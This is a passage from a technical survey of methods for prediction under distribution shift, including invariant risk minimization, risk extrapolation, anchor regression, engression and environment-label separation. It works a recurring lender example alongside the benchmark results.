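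IRM imposes a weaker condition than invariant causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with an example in which a feature X₁ causes Y, and Y causes a feature X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regression on both features puts most of the weight on X₂, with a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the variance of the errors differs between environments. IRM accepts it because, for the usual losses, only the average of Y given φ(X) has to match across environments.

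### Negative weights on environments

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, stay closer to worst-case training. When the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of m training environments, the adversary chooses weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, so the worst case is simply the highest risk. Risk extrapolation (REx) keeps the sum at 1 but lets each weight fall to some negative minimum λ_min:

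$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\sum_e\lambda_eR_e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e.$$

Suppose a model has risks of 0.1 and 0.3 in two environments. If the adversary's weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, the worst-case risk is 0.3. If the weights can be as low as −1 but must still sum to 1, the adversary puts a weight of 2 on the harder environment and −1 on the easier one, and the worst-case risk is 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Risk rises by 0.2 from the easier environment to the harder one, and the objective allows for a further rise of the same size.

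The lender's min-max choice switches from top-ups to jobs once the minimum weight is below −0.5. At a minimum weight of −1, for example, lending based on top-ups has a worst case of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, while lending based on jobs stays at 25%.

A mixture with negative weights can correspond to a real market here. Weights of 2 on B and −1 on A give a market in which top-ups mislead in 30% of cases, and weights of 8 and −7 give exactly the new market, with 90%. Beyond 9 and −8, some probabilities would be negative, so no real market corresponds to the weights, although one can still compute the objective. The method succeeds because the new market differs from B in the same direction as B differs from A, but by more. If it differed in some other respect, such as the repayment rate of people with steady jobs, no weights on A and B would reproduce it.

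As the minimum weight goes to minus infinity, the objective demands equal risks in all environments. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to penalise the variance of the risks:

$$\min_f\;\sum_eR_e(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

Either version can favor a less accurate model. With a minimum weight of −1, a rule with errors of 20% in market A and 25% in market B has an extrapolated worst case of 30%, so the objective ranks it below a rule with errors of 25% in both markets, even though the first rule is at least as accurate in each. This is a problem when one environment is inherently harder to predict. On simulated tasks where the noise in Y differed between environments, REx did poorly and IRM did well. REx did better than IRM on image tasks that combined concept drift with covariate shift.

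### When equal risks single out the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, comparing a single number per environment can reveal what causes what. The features must include all the direct causes of the label. The environments must differ through interventions on the features that leave the mechanism producing the label unchanged. The label must be equally hard to predict at every value of the features.

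In a linear model with squared error, three different interventions on each feature are then enough, where an intervention sets the feature to a fixed value for everyone. If a model gives a feature the wrong coefficient, setting that feature to x adds a term proportional to x to the model's error, so its risk is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic can take the same value at two points but not at three. For example, if the true coefficient is 2 and the model uses 1.5, the extra squared error is 0.25x². Setting x to −1 and to 1 gives equal risks, but setting it to 2 gives a higher risk, which reveals the wrong coefficient.

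Few lenders can set their customers' top-ups, let alone to three values. Markets differ in many ways at once, possibly including the mechanism of repayment, for instance if one country's courts enforce debts and another's don't. The theorem shows what equal risks could establish in a good experiment, but ordinary business records come from much less controlled conditions.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a task built from MNIST's handwritten digits, in which the model has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, except in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other. In the test environment, the colour disagreed with the label in 90% of cases. The task has the same structure as the lender's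 example, with digits in place of jobs and colours in place of top-ups.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst case over the two training environments | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| REx, variance penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ceiling for a model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

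The second and fourth rows come from Krueger and colleagues. Worst-case training over the environments fails almost as badly as ERM, which we would expect from the lender calculation.

The result made IRM well known, but the comparison with ERM favored IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused the same settings. Someone entering a new market has no such test results to use when choosing settings.

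A misleading colour can also come from covariate shift rather than concept drift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of the task that creates the colour correlation by selecting images in a way that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so an invariance penalty has nothing to correct in a flexible model.

### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, which has one unstable feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that the number needed can grow with the number of unstable features. They assume that the label's relationship to some features is the same in every environment, that its relationship to the others varies, and that the data are a linear mixture of both kinds. IRM finds the best invariant model if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise,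 some model that relies on unstable features satisfies IRM's constraint with a lower training loss, so IRM returns that model.

The reason is that changes in unstable features can cancel out. Suppose the lender computes two scores, one from top-ups and one from night-time calls. In market A, repayers average 2 points more than defaulters on the first score and 1 point more on the second. In market B, these gaps are 1 and 2. The sum of the scores is then 3 points higher on average among repayers in both markets, and if the scores are otherwise distributed alike, it predicts repayment in the same way in both. The sum looks invariant, although neither score is. In a third market with gaps of 1 and 1, the sum would average only 2 points higher among repayers, which would show that it is not invariant. No other combination of the two scores would match in all three markets.

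High-dimensional data may contain thousands of unstable features, and few developers have thousands of environments. However, Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two are enough if the features and labels take finitely many values and the environments vary according to an analytic formula, one whose behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere. With finitely many values, there are only finitely many ways to group the cases, and an unstable grouping would have the same relationship to the label in both environments only by coincidence. Continuous scores allow infinitely many combinations, and training can search for one whose relationship to the label matches in both.

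How the training environments vary matters as much as how many there are. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that changes continuously but starts to change in a different way outside the training range. In this family, even infinitely many training environments are not enough to identify which relationships will continue to hold.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more negative result for non-linear models. They construct a model that uses only stable features on inputs like those in training and all features on other inputs. In training it is nearly indistinguishable from the ideal model, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows. In an environment far from the training ones it behaves like ERM, and if the unstable correlations reverse, it is almost always wrong. They extend the result to REx and other alternatives. The theorem proves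 that such a model exists and can score well on the objective, but not that ordinary training would find it, though nothing in the objective prevents this.

### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues' criticism of the practical version of IRM applies even with unlimited data. The penalty tests only whether scaling all the predictions together would lower the loss, so a model can pass by being overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others.

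In their example, put in the lender's terms, a customer's job points to the wrong outcome in 10% of cases in every market, while top-ups do so in 20% of cases in one market and 25% in the other. Among customers whose job and top-ups both point to repayment, 97.3% repay in the first market and 96.4% in the second. Among those with a steady job but low top-ups, 69.2% and 75% repay, respectively. With the strictest penalty, the practical method predicts 97.8% for the first group and 64.7% for the second. The first prediction is too high in both markets and the second is too low in both, but the errors cancel exactly in the gradient.

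When top-ups mislead in 90% of cases, this model has a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the model that uses only jobs. Adding training markets where top-ups mislead in fewer than 28% of cases changes nothing. All three models make the same yes-or-no decisions at a 50% threshold, so the higher loss comes from worse probability estimates. A lender that lends only when the default risk is below one in six would, using this model, refuse customers with steady jobs and low top-ups, although nearly 99% of them repay in the new market.

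The bilevel version of IRM finds the right model in this example, so the problem is the shortcut, not the idea. In tests with real networks, the practical version did about as well as ERM here. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM and reports better results on two versions of Colored MNIST. Its test losses were 0.64 and 0.29, close to an ideal model's 0.58 and 0.24, while IRM trained in the same way had 0.69 and 0.47. Predicting 50% for every image also gives a loss of 0.69.

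Sampling noise is a separate problem, and it affects the bilevel version too. If customers' jobs are truly misleading in 25% of cases in each of three markets, the lender's records might show 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. No useful model is then exactly invariant, so a method that requires exact invariance ignores every feature. The penalty has to be weak enough to allow for noise, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its strength.

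### Benchmarks with images and tables

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, asked whether any of these methods helps once ERM gets equal care. They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, each divided into several domains (their word for environments), and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods. They gave ERM a modern network, varied the training images by cropping and recolouring them, and tuned every method in the same way. They also compared three ways of choosing a method's settings:

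| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST: ERM / IRM / group worst case | Average of all seven: ERM / IRM / group worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases from the training domains | 52.0% / 51.8% / 52.0% | 67.0% / 66.0% / 65.5% |
| One training domain left out at a time | 34.2% / 36.3% / 32.2% | 63.8% / 62.9% / 61.8% |
| Cases from the test domain | 58.5% / 70.2% / 61.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% / 68.4% |

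No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. IRM has a large lead on Colored MNIST only when the settings are chosen using data from the test domain. (These accuracies average over all choices of test domain, so they are not comparable with the earlier table.) Krueger and colleagues ran REx on four of the datasets, and it also performed about as well as ERM.

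Defenders of invariance methods can argue that most of this suite does not test them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that only Colored MNIST changes the relationship between images and labels. In the other six datasets, the domain changes what the pictures look like, for example from photographs to cartoons, but a dog is still labelled a dog. The results are therefore good evidence that IRM does not help with new kinds of picture, but they do not show how it would perform on real data where P(Y|X) changes.

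Tabular data is a better test of that. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models that used only causal features with models that used all features, on real data from several domains. The models restricted to causal features did not transfer better. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites an earlier study by Hardt and Kim in which restricting a model to causal variables reduced its accuracy.

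The theory suggests two explanations. First, a feature that does not cause the label can be worth keeping even when its relationship with the label changes. The lender makes fewer errors using top-ups than using jobs in every market where top-ups mislead in less than a quarter of cases, so discarding them helps only after a large change. Second, if a table omits some causes of the label, even the relationship between the recorded causes and the label can change from place to place. Missing variables may also explain the WhyShift results.

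*When Shift Happens* (2025) links the strong performance of ordinary methods on real tabular data to another property of the data, which is that most features are causes of the label rather than effects. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the label determines the colour. An invariance method can help most when the data include a feature that is strongly affected by the label and whose relationship to the label varies from place to place. A lender can often tell whether its data include such a feature from what the columns mean.

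### Overlap and necessary conditions

As with covariate shift, even an invariant relationship doesn't help with kinds of customer missing from the old records. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the training environments together cover every value of the causal features, though the frequencies of those values may change. It cites a 2021 result by Ahuja and colleagues that generalisation is impossible without such coverage, even in a simple linear setting.

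Vuong and colleagues then distinguish the necessary conditions for success from the sufficient ones. A successful model must be optimal in every training environment, and its representation must keep all the information in the stable features. Success is guaranteed if any one of several further conditions also holds, such as the representation responding only to the stable features, or the training environments covering every combination of stable and unstable ones. Nobody can verify these further conditions with only a few environments. Methods that pursue them anyway may discard stable information, and Vuong and colleagues give this as the reason such methods so often fail to beat ERM.

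The argument applies better to photographs than to the lender because it defines success as a single model that is optimal in every environment. For customers with steady jobs and low top-ups, the best prediction is 25% in A and 43% in B, so no model is optimal in both. When unstable features carry real information about the label, an invariant model must lose some training accuracy and therefore fails the first necessary condition. The warning about lost information still holds, and a representation that removes top-ups should distinguish permanent jobs from temporary ones.

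### What a held-out environment can show

The most useful check for a practitioner is to train on all environments but one and test on the one left out. Accuracy in that test can mislead if it is considered alone. If the lender trains on A and tests on B, lending according to top-ups errs in 20% of cases and lending according to jobs errs in 25%, so a lender that picks the more accurate rule will pick top-ups. The warning sign is that the error for top-ups was only 10% in A, while the error for jobs was 25% in both markets. The lender should therefore compare repayment rates among customers with the same prediction in each market, as well as overall accuracy.

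Leaving out an environment also requires a reasonable number of environments. Colored MNIST has only two for training, and when one is left out, the other contains no information about what varies. This probably explains the low scores in the second row of the DomainBed table.

Small samples can hide instability. With 125 high top-up customers in each market, the difference in repayment rates has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the lender would only just detect the fall from 90% to 80%. It would probably miss a fall of 5 points, which could be the start of a much larger change. A weak test is harmless for Peters and colleagues' purpose, because more subsets survive and the method identifies fewer causes. But it makes unstable features look safe to someone who wants to use a surviving subset to make predictions.

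If a relationship was the same in every old market, more data from those markets can't show whether it will hold in the new one. If top-ups had misled in 10% of cases in both A and B, they would have passed every test and still failed in the new market. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call each method's invariance assumption untestable. They add that leaving out one domain at a time assumes that the old and new domains come from a common pool. If they do, a rule fixed in advance and checked on five old markets has about a one in six chance of doing worse in the new market than in any of the old ones. That estimate doesn't hold if the lender is entering the new market because it is unlike the others. The lender then needs a reason to think that whatever makes the market different doesn't change the link between jobs and repayment.

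## Extrapolating with a model of what the shift acts on

A lender may have such a reason if it knows what made the new market different. For example, if a promotion there has made people buy more airtime while their incomes stayed the same, high top-ups indicate less income there than at home. A model of what the promotion acts on can predict the new relationship, even if no training market had it.

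"Extrapolation" can also mean an easier problem, in which the relationship stays the same but the new market has feature values that never occurred in training.

### Feature values beyond the training range

Suppose customers at home top up by 0 to 20 dollars a month, and some in the new market top up by 25. The records contain nobody at 25, so any prediction there depends on an assumption about the function that links top-ups to the amount a customer can repay. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) works out how far apart two functions that agree on the data can be beyond it, under various assumptions. Two straight lines that agree up to 20 also agree at 25. Two functions that never rise or fall by more than 1 dollar per dollar of top-up can agree up to 20 and differ by as much as 10 dollars at 25. If the lender assumes only that the function is increasing, the difference has no limit.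 In practice, decision trees keep predicting the value at the edge of the data, while neural networks that fit the training data equally well can disagree widely beyond it.

Their method, engression, gets more out of the same records by assuming that noise enters before the function g is applied:

$$Y=g(X+\eta)\quad\text{instead of}\quad Y=g(X)+\eta .$$

This could suit the lender if customers also give and receive airtime privately, so that their real use differs from their recorded top-ups by up to 5 dollars. Some customers with recorded top-ups of 20 then use 25, and their repayments show the value of g at 25. If the noise came after g, every outcome would be a noisy value of g at 20 or below.

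The extra information is in the spread of outcomes, which a model of the average ignores. Engression therefore trains a network that takes the features and random numbers ε and produces simulated outcomes. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y-g(X,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon)-g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big],$$

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term pulls the simulated outcomes towards the real ones, and the second keeps them from all being the same. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers g up to the edge of the data plus the largest value of the noise, here 25. The proof requires g to be smooth, nonlinear and either always increasing or always decreasing, and the noise to be symmetric and independent of X. More noise allows the method to extrapolate further.

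Shen and Meinshausen tested engression on 590 combinations of real variables and cut-off points, training on one side of the cut-off and testing on the other. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error was more than 10% above the best method's in 28% of the combinations, compared with 54% for linear regression and 56% for a neural network trained on squared error. Linear regression did about as well as the network, perhaps because many real relationships are close to linear outside the training range. When the noise is added after the function is applied, engression can default to extrapolating in a straight line, which they prove for a simple quadratic case.

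Training and test cases in these experiments came from the same datasets, which fits the method's assumption that P(Y|X) does not change. An intervention that changes g or the noise violates that assumption. The promotion would violate it if it raised recorded top-ups without changing what customers can repay.

### A shift that acts on the features

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use a linear model for this second kind of extrapolation:

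$$X=A+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta^\star X+\xi .$$

Let X be a customer's top-ups and Y the amount the customer can repay, both measured from the home average. A is the outside shift, such as the promotion, and is zero at home. The noise terms η and ξ have mean zero and are independent of A. They may be correlated because an unrecorded variable (a hidden confounder) can affect both. Here the confounder is income, which raises both top-ups and repayment. The causal slope β\* is the effect of top-ups themselves on repayment. For instance, a customer with airtime can find more work.

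Only A changes between markets, but this also changes P(Y|X). Let η be income and ξ be income plus independent noise with variance 1, and set β\* and the variance of income to 1. At home, top-ups equal income in these units, so a customer with top-ups x can repay 2x on average, with x coming from the effect of airtime and x from income. A promotion that adds a to everyone's top-ups lowers this average to 2x − a, because a customer with top-ups x now has an income of only x − a.

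To find the best slope b for an unknown shift, write out the error as Y − bX = (β\* − b)(A + η) + ξ. Squaring it and taking the average gives

$$R(b)=(\beta^\star-b)^2\big(\mathbb{E}[A^2]+\Sigma_\eta\big)+2(\beta^\star-b)\,\Sigma_{\eta\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2,$$

where Σ_η is the variance of η, Σ_ηξ its covariance with ξ, and σ_ξ² the variance of ξ. The loss grows with the size of the shift, so if the lender assumes that E[A²] is at most M, the worst case is E[A²] = M. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the robust slope

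$$b_{\text{rob}}=\beta^\star+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\eta\xi}.$$

The same formula holds for multiple features, with vectors and matrices in place of the numbers. In the example, Σ_η and Σ_ηξ are both 1, and σ_ξ² is 2. Setting M = 0 gives ordinary least squares on home data, with a slope of 2, while M = 3 gives a slope of 1.25.

| Slope | Loss at home | Worst loss, M = 3 | Worst loss, M = 15 |
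|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (least squares) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.25 (robust for M = 3) | 1.56 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The causal slope has the same loss however large the promotion is, but it ignores the information that top-ups give about income. For M below 1, even least squares has a lower worst-case loss than the causal slope. The robust slope uses only part of that information, which limits the loss from promotions up to a certain size. Worst-case training helps here because the set of possible shifts contains only changes that act through A. When the set allows any reweighting of the cases, worst-case training often produces the same model as ordinary training.

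These results all depend on the shift acting on top-ups. Suppose instead that incomes in the new market are higher by 1.73, which raises average top-ups by as much as a promotion with M = 3 could. Top-ups then remain as good a sign of income as they were in the home market. The loss is 1 for the least-squares slope of 2, 3.25 for the robust slope and 5 for the causal slope, so least squares is now the best of the three instead of the worst.

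The lender cannot tell from unlabelled customers in the new market which of the two changes has happened, because average top-ups rise by 1.73 in both. If the lender knows that a promotion caused the rise, it can subtract 1.73 from its old predictions and bring the loss back to 1. If it makes the same correction when incomes have risen, the loss goes from 1 to 4. Kostin and colleagues exclude shifts that act directly on the label or on hidden confounders. A change in β\*, or in how income affects repayment, would also violate the model's assumptions.

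### Learning the shifts from the training markets

The lender may know neither the size of the shift nor what it acts on. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Anchor regression*, uses differences between training environments to estimate both. The anchor is a variable from outside the system, such as the market or the date, that may affect the features, the label and the hidden confounders. If the anchor is the market e, the method minimises

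$$\sum_e\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-bx_i)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e(b)^2\Big],$$

where n_e is the number of cases in the market and r̄_e(b) is the average error there. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears and the result is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the average error in each market has to get closer to zero.

If an outside change raised top-ups by 1 in one of two equally large training markets and lowered them by 1 in the other, a slope of b gives average errors of 1 − b and b − 1. Pooled least squares gives a slope of 1.5, γ = 3 gives 1.25, and the slope approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows. The slope of 1.25 is the robust slope for M = 3 because the squared training shifts average 1 and γ multiplies that average by 3.

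Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, the anchor objective equals the worst-case squared error over shifts in the same directions as those in training, with squared sizes up to γ times as large. Setting γ = 3 protects the lender against promotions up to 1.73 times as large as those it has seen.

The guarantee also covers shifts in income, provided the training markets differed in income. If the two markets had incomes 1 above and 1 below average, the average errors would be 2 − b and b − 2, and the penalty would keep the slope at 2. The lender does not need to know which variable moved. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the anchor shifts the hidden confounder and a model that uses the true causal slope does worse than least squares for every size of shift.

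The guarantee no longer applies if the training markets differed only in promotions and the new one differs in income, or if an intervention changes the slopes or the amount of noise rather than moving variables up or down. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) removes part of this restriction with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). Suppose a promotion raises some customers' top-ups and lowers others', so that the average stays the same but A has a variance of 1. With the market as its anchor, anchor regression finds no difference in average errors and returns pooled least squares. DRIG penalises how far the loss in each market exceeds the loss in the easiest one, so it can use the change in spread. With equal weights on the home and promotion markets, a penalty parameter of 6 gives the slope of 1.25. DRIG requires a reference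 environment with the smallest interventions, and it still assumes that the causal slopes among the recorded variables do not change.

### Anchor regression in intensive care

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested the idea on 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. The hospitals differed in equipment, treatment policies and kinds of patient. Six databases were broadly similar, and they tested on each of these after training on the other five. They also trained on all six and tested on three less typical databases, which covered a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records.

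One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. Londschien and colleagues used linear anchor regression and their own decision-tree version, which lacks the linear method's guarantee. With a suitable γ, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by about 1–3% on three databases.

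These gains are larger than they look, because for several databases a model trained only on local data needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as it needed to match the same model without the anchor penalty. At the children's hospital, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor models, so a hospital this different from the others would do better to collect some data of its own.

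Choosing γ was difficult. Leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the unusual ones. Setting γ from the expected size of the shift did not work well either. In the linear models, increasing the ordinary penalty on large coefficients tenfold reduced the best γ about tenfold.

The data also violated the theory's implication that the noise has the same size in every hospital. The differences in error between hospitals were much larger than the changes in error from using anchor regression, so the hospitals with the highest error were not always those with the largest shift. Anchor regression still improved some results when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes, even though these do not come from outside the system, since hospitals typically assign them at the end of a stay. These results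 suggest that the method can help somewhat even when its assumptions are only roughly true, but its guarantee does not cover such cases.

### Directions in which training never varied

In the linear shift model, only the outside shifts separate the effect of top-ups from the effect of income. If the lender has home records alone, it knows that the variance of top-ups is 1, that the least-squares slope is 2 and that the remaining error is 1. Several models fit these facts equally well:

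| Causal slope β\* | Covariance of η and ξ | Variance of ξ | Robust slope for M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The lender cannot tell which row is true by collecting more home records. The worst-case loss of a given slope differs from row to row, so the robust risk is only partly identified. With several features, the same problem arises in every direction in which the training environments did not vary. If promotions changed top-ups but nothing changed night-time calls, the lender can separate cause from confounding for top-ups but not for calls. Anchor regression avoids this problem because its guarantee covers only shifts in directions that varied in training.

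Kostin and colleagues instead take a further worst case over all the models that fit the training data. They have to assume a limit C on the length of β\*, since otherwise the worst case can be infinite. Let γ be the size of the shift in seen directions, with M_seen describing those directions, and γ′ its size in the unseen directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. The worst-case robust risk of a model with coefficients b is

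$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top b\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^S-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^S-b)+R_0(b).$$

Here β^S is the part of β\* that the training shifts identify, C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²) is the greatest possible length of the rest, and R₀(b) is the loss at home. The first term penalizes reliance on features in unseen directions, the second penalizes deviation from the causal coefficients in seen directions, and the third penalizes error at home.

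For a lender with only home records, a shift of size 3 and C = 2, this becomes 3(2 + |b|)² + (2 − b)² + 1. The least-squares slope of 2 has a worst case of 49. A slope of 0 has the lowest worst case, 17, so the min-max model ignores top-ups. In this example, it ignores them whenever the unseen shift is at least 1 and makes partial use of them for smaller shifts.

This advice depends heavily on C, which allows the effect of top-ups to be anywhere from −2 to 2. If the lender is sure the effect is not negative, the best slope is 1 and the worst case falls from 17 to 5. A defensible claim about the sign of an effect can therefore lower the worst case more than any amount of home data.

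Kostin and colleagues tested their method on gene activity in single cells. They used each of 28 genes in turn as the label, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as features. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three feature genes. The share of test cells that came from experiments on the other two feature genes ranged from 0% to 100%.

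When the test contained only the familiar intervention, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error. When some interventions were new, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and they fell further behind the new method as the share of new interventions grew. The new method's error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger. This result was not guaranteed, because real gene activity need not follow the linear model. But the experiments did fit one of the method's main assumptions, because every intervention acted on a feature rather than on the label. Shifts in the label or in a hidden confounder would break this method's guarantee too.

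### Inferring the new relationship from a consequence of the label

The linear shift model would fail if courts in the new market did not enforce debts, because that would change how repayment comes about. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) allows the mechanism that produces the label to change and relies instead on something that the label causes.

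Suppose another company already lends in the new market and shares its customers' top-ups and later phone use, but not their repayment records. Companies in both markets restrict the lines of people who default, so repayers make 10 calls a day on average and defaulters make 4. If H customers in the new market average 5.5 calls and a share p of them repay, then

$$10p+4(1-p)=5.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{5.5-4}{10-4}=25\%.$$

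If L customers average 8.8 calls, 80% of them repay. The lender now knows that it should lend to L customers and refuse H customers, although it has no repayment records from the new market. Inferring this from features alone requires an assumption, here that repayment affects phone use in the same way in both markets. The calculation resembles the earlier estimate of the overall repayment rate under prior shift, but the lender does it separately for each group. It can then apply these rates to new applicants, who have no later phone use to examine.

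Goddard and Xiang call the general property environment-label separation. It holds if

$$P_e(Y=y\mid X=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big),$$

where ρ is the same in every environment, and ψ may change but can be estimated without labels. In the example, ψ is the average number of calls in each group, and ρ is the formula that turns it into a repayment rate.

They give sufficient conditions for this in terms of causes:

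- The label directly causes the consequence, and the mechanism and noise that produce the consequence are the same in every environment.
- The features x include all other direct causes of the consequence, and none of them is itself an effect of the label.
- With K possible labels, there are K − 1 such consequences, whose averages differ enough between labels for the equations to have a single solution.

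The causes of the label may change in any way, and some may be hidden, as long as the hidden ones do not also cause the consequence. This condition is hard for the lender to meet, since richer people probably make more calls whether or not they repay. If the lender does not record income, a change in income would distort the estimate.

The method fails under interventions on the consequence. If companies in the new market restrict lines less, so that defaulters make 8 calls instead of 4, a group with a 25% repayment rate averages 8.5 calls. The lender would infer a rate of 75% and could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

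The estimate also requires a consequence that differs clearly between the labels. If the number of calls has a standard deviation of 3 among both repayers and defaulters, the 25% estimate from 100 customers has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 8 from 100 repayment records. If repayers averaged 10 calls and defaulters 9, the margin would be nearly 60 points.

Users may not know which features are stable consequences. Goddard and Xiang's algorithm tries combinations of consequences and other features, and scores each by its estimated error in the target setting plus a penalty for instability across the training environments. The error estimate assumes the predicted probabilities are accurate, so an invalid combination could score well if it produces confident but wrong predictions. The penalty partly protects against this, but it cannot detect a mechanism that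 changes only in the target setting. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of features.

In simulations with two labels and one stable consequence, the method classified about 95% of cases correctly. An ordinary neural network classified about 45% correctly, because the causes of the label changed drastically between training and test.

The test on real data used the light tunnel, a tabletop laboratory in which a coloured lamp shines through polarising filters onto sensors. The task was to classify the brightness of the green light into three levels. There were three environments, with brightness limited to a low, medium or high range. Goddard and Xiang trained on two environments and tested on the third, drawing 1,000 random subsamples for each choice of test environment. The neural-network version of their method was the most accurate in all three cases. Ordinary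 networks and logistic regression reached at most about 50% accuracy when the test range was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium.

This is a favourable test, because the experimenters changed the brightness but not how it affects the sensors. They also set the brightness at random, so no other recorded variable caused it. The change was therefore close to a prior shift, for which simpler corrections exist, but the comparison included none of them. The simulations match the method's purpose better, but Goddard and Xiang designed them to meet its conditions.

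### Sparse joint shift

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduced a related model called sparse joint shift. It allows the joint distribution of the label and a few features to change in any way, and assumes that the other features keep the same distribution given the label and those few. Prior shift, where only the label distribution changes, and covariate shift in a few features are both special cases. The paper's method uses labelled training data and unlabelled target data to estimate which features have shifted and how much accuracy an existing model will lose.

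In the lender's example, sparse joint shift allows top-ups and repayment to change together, but requires the whole distribution of calls to stay the same for a given level of top-ups and repayment outcome. Goddard and Xiang need only the average of that distribution to stay the same. They also point out that they aim to build a classifier rather than judge an existing one.

The difference in purpose is smaller than it seems. Write x_I for the features that shift. Once someone has estimated how much more or less common each combination of x_I and label has become, Bayes' rule gives the new relationship for all features together:

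$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x_I,y)}{P(x_I,y)}.$$

For example, an H customer's phone use might indicate a 95% chance of repayment at home, or odds of 19 to 1. If the repayment rate of H customers has fallen from 90% to 25%, their odds have fallen by a factor of 27, so this customer's odds are now 19 to 27, a 41% chance of repayment.

It is hard to find the few features that shifted and estimate the ratios without labels. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) identifies inconsistencies in the original estimation algorithms that could make the best solution harder to find, and suggests improvements. The model no longer holds if an intervention changes how the supposedly stable features depend on the label. For example, if companies in the new market treat defaulters' phone lines differently, sparse joint shift fails for the same reason that environment-label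 separation does.

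## Assuming that the relationship changes slowly

A lender that stays in its home market can also face concept drift, because next month's customers may not repay like last year's. But unlike a lender entering a new country, it keeps receiving repayment records. If the relationship changes slowly, recent records describe the next customers almost correctly, and the lender doesn't need to model what is causing the change.

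### How many past cases to use

Let the drift rate Δ be the most by which any candidate rule's expected loss can change from one case to the next. A lender that judges rules on its last r cases faces two errors. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. Staleness grows with r, because the oldest case in the window may be out of date by rΔ. With both constants set to one, the total is at most

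$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r}+r\Delta,\qquad\text{which is smallest at } r=(2\Delta)^{-2/3},\text{ where it equals about } 1.9\,\Delta^{1/3}.$$

For Δ = 0.001, the best window is about 63 cases and the error is about 0.19. The error is proportional to the cube root of Δ, so the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error. Because Δ is a rate per case, a lender with ten times as many loans a month has a tenth of the drift per loan and less than half the error.

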